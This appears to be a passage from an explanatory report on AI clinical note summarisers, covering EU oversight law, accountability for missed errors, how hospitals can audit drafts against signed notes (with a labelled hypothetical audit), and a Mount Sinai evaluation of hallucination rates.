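Unlike the American guidance, the European Union's AI Act makes effective human oversight a legal requirement for the design of high-risk AI systems. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems, including their interfaces, so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and remain aware of automation bias. Awareness of this bias is a weak remedy, because physicians with 20 hours of AI training still followed planted errors.

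Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. A clinical summariser would usually count as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside body's approval before sale, so a simple scribe may not be covered. The Act, as passed in 2024, applied the high-risk rules to such devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until as late as August 2028.

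### Who should answer for a missed error

The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, stated in an April 2024 policy that the physician is "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and should be accountable for any harm (quoted in Ashoo). The federation accepted that physicians may be unable to explain how a complex system reached its output, but still expects them to interpret that output and justify their decisions.

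There are good reasons for this view. The signing clinician is usually the last person who can stop an error before someone acts on it, and often the only one who knows the patient and has the authority to change the note. Ashoo points out that doctors already answer for decisions based on laboratory tests and older software. If the doctor, the hospital and the developer shared the duty without a clear division, each could assume that another had done the checking. Accountability may also make people more careful, as higher payments for correct answers did in one experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues.

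The counterargument is that responsibility should go with control, and a clinician typically doesn't choose the model, the display or the number of drafts in a shift. Ashoo divides the checking of an AI answer into three steps: confirming that the sources contain what the answer claims, that the model interpreted them correctly, and that the conclusion follows and suits the patient. The first is straightforward, but by the third the physician may have to redo the work. For a hospital course, a source link handles the first step, but finding what the summary left out of 580 source sentences can mean reading most of them. If a hospital allows two minutes for this, it benefits from the time saved while the doctor bears the risk.

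The FDA already accepts a version of this argument for urgent decisions, where it doesn't rely on clinicians to do a review they have no time for. A ward doctor with ten discharges to complete before noon has more time than a clinician treating a stroke, but perhaps not enough to review each summary.

Clinicians who can't check a draft could be expected to discard it and write the note themselves. This is realistic while the tool is new, but much less so once the clinic has booked extra patients into the time the tool saves.

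Much of the disagreement is about whether a reasonably careful clinician would have caught the error, which a hospital can measure. A doctor has a poor excuse for signing a summary with a kind of error that nearly all colleagues remove. But if most clinicians miss it, as they did with wrongly expanded abbreviations in the paediatric trial, the developer and the hospital can prevent the next case by changing the software, whereas disciplining one doctor won't.

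It therefore seems fairest to hold clinicians responsible for checks they could realistically have made, and hospitals and developers responsible for making those checks practical and testing whether they work. Courts and licensing boards may divide the blame differently. NHS England warns hospitals that they may still be liable for claims involving AI products, and recommends contracts that set out the supplier's share of the liability.

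### Auditing the draft and the signed note

A hospital can measure review by comparing three documents: the draft, the signed note and the source record.

1. Save the draft exactly as the clinician first saw it, the record as it stood at that moment, and the signed note.
2. Pick notes at random after sign-off, so that nobody reads a draft more carefully because of the audit.
3. Have two clinicians who did not write the notes independently compare both versions with the record.
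4. Sort each error by type and seriousness, and mark whether the signing clinician removed it, left it or added it.

Neither edit distance nor incident reports can replace the third step, because neither shows which errors remain.

Without a copy of the patient record saved at the time of drafting, auditors might blame the model for overlooking a result that didn't exist yet. In the Stanford trial of hospital courses, according to epocrates, many of the missing items were events that happened after the software wrote its overnight draft, or laboratory and pathology results stored outside the clinical notes. A later draft would include the new events, but including the stored results would require a connection to another database.

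The record can also be a misleading standard if it contains earlier AI-written notes. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), researchers inserted tentative, unsupported diagnoses into old hospital records and had models summarise them. A clinician reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and found that the inserted diagnosis had carried over in 10, each time as a possibility. This is not a general rate, because the researchers chose the pairs to cover different conditions and the clinician considered only 14 of the 24 insertions unsupported.

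Auditors can miss an error if they check a summary only against the patient's record. If in March a doctor signs off a summary containing an invented diagnosis, a summary that repeats it in May will match the record. For important statements, auditors should go back to the original test result or to the clinician who made the diagnosis.

### An invented audit of 200 notes

Suppose a hospital audits 200 signed notes that began as AI drafts. "Late events" are important developments that happened after the AI wrote the draft but before the clinician signed the note, so the draft could not have included them.

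| Type of error | In the drafts | Removed | Left | Added by clinicians | In the signed notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported additions | 30 | 24 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Wrong expansions | 20 | 5 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Wrong doses, dates and values | 24 | 18 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Important omissions | 90 | 36 | 54 | 9 | 63 |
| Late events missing | 16 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 180 | 95 | 85 | 15 | 100 |

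The clinicians caught 95 of the 180 errors (53%) but added 15 new ones, so the total fell by only 44%. Most of the new errors were omissions, which a clinician can easily cause by cutting a long draft.

The counts for each type of error are more useful than the total. Stopping the model from expanding ambiguous abbreviations could remove up to 15 errors from the signed notes, whereas clinicians would prevent 12 if they caught every unsupported addition and wrong value in the drafts. Omissions are the largest problem, so the hospital might try a short list of likely omissions and then repeat the audit.

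An audit of this size is large enough to rank the problems. Reviewers caught 80% of unsupported additions (95% confidence interval about 63% to 90%) and 25% of wrong expansions (11% to 47%), with the intervals assuming that errors are independent. The audit is far too small to grade individuals. With 40 clinicians, each would have five notes and between four and five errors on average, so a low score could easily be bad luck.

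An audit of 200 signed notes is too small to rule out rare serious errors. Even if the auditors found none, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, because at that rate a sample of 200 would contain no serious errors about 5% of the time (0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A hospital that signs 1,000 such notes a week would then have about 15 serious errors a week.

The hospital should also audit some notes written without AI. If 200 of those notes contained 130 comparable errors, the tool would be an improvement despite the mediocre catch rate, and withdrawing it could make the records worse.

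The main obstacle is the amount of work. At the pace of VeriFact's labellers, one auditor would need about 240 hours to check the 5,800 sentences in 200 visit notes. A judge model could reduce the number of sentences to check. Suppose it flags 600 draft sentences. The auditors check all of these and a random tenth of the other 5,200, which takes about 47 hours. Each error in the random tenth counts as ten, so if they find two, the estimate for the unflagged sentences is 20 errors. An estimate based on two errors is very rough, but without it the hospital might assume that the judge model missed nothing. The auditors would still have to check the clinicians' edits and read the record for omissions.

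The hospital also needs to repeat the audit after each model update. NHS England advises hospitals to secure contractual rights to monitor a product's performance, including when the supplier updates the model.

### The Mount Sinai evaluation

An August 2026 medRxiv preprint by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated IP Insights, an Epic tool that summarises hospital patients' records, across the seven hospitals of New York's Mount Sinai system. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) gives the main results. The tool produced 706 summaries for 445 hospital encounters.

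The 12% in that headline is the share of facts, not summaries, that an automated detector flagged as hallucinations. The researchers developed the detector, which splits each summary into single facts, on 30 summaries and compared it with physicians' judgements on five more. They then ran it on the remaining 671 summaries, where it flagged 11.79% of 40,452 facts, or about seven per summary.

Yesil Science describes these facts as fabricated, which is stronger than the evidence allows. The physicians checked 295 facts, not the 40,452, and agreed with the detector on all but nine (96.95%). If the detector was wrong equally often elsewhere, the true rate could range from about 9%, if every mistake was a false alarm, to about 15%, if every mistake was a missed hallucination. This range is uncertain because the checked facts came from only five summaries, so one unusual patient could account for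 most of the disagreements. The percentage also doesn't measure how many of the flagged facts could have harmed a patient.

The tool read an average of only 5.8% of the notes available for a patient, which Yesil Science calls cherry-picking. A low share isn't necessarily a fault, because hospital notes repeat one another and the most recent few may contain most of what a doctor needs. The detector didn't measure how often an important fact appeared only in the unread notes, which matters more than the share read. At a minimum, the display should show which notes the software used, in line with the FDA's advice on missing information.

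The summaries also varied from one run to the next. When the tool generated a second summary for comparison, only 37.9% of 385 pairs had the same meaning, so a doctor who checks one version has not checked the one a colleague generates later. An audit has to use the text the clinician saw, because running the tool again may produce a different summary.

Of the clinicians surveyed, 97.8% found the tool easy to use, but only 46.1% used it frequently and 45.3% expected it to make them more efficient. It seems worrying that 45.9% felt comfortable relying on the output with little verification, since the average summary had about seven flagged facts. Yesil Science instead interprets that 45.9% as a sign of scepticism.
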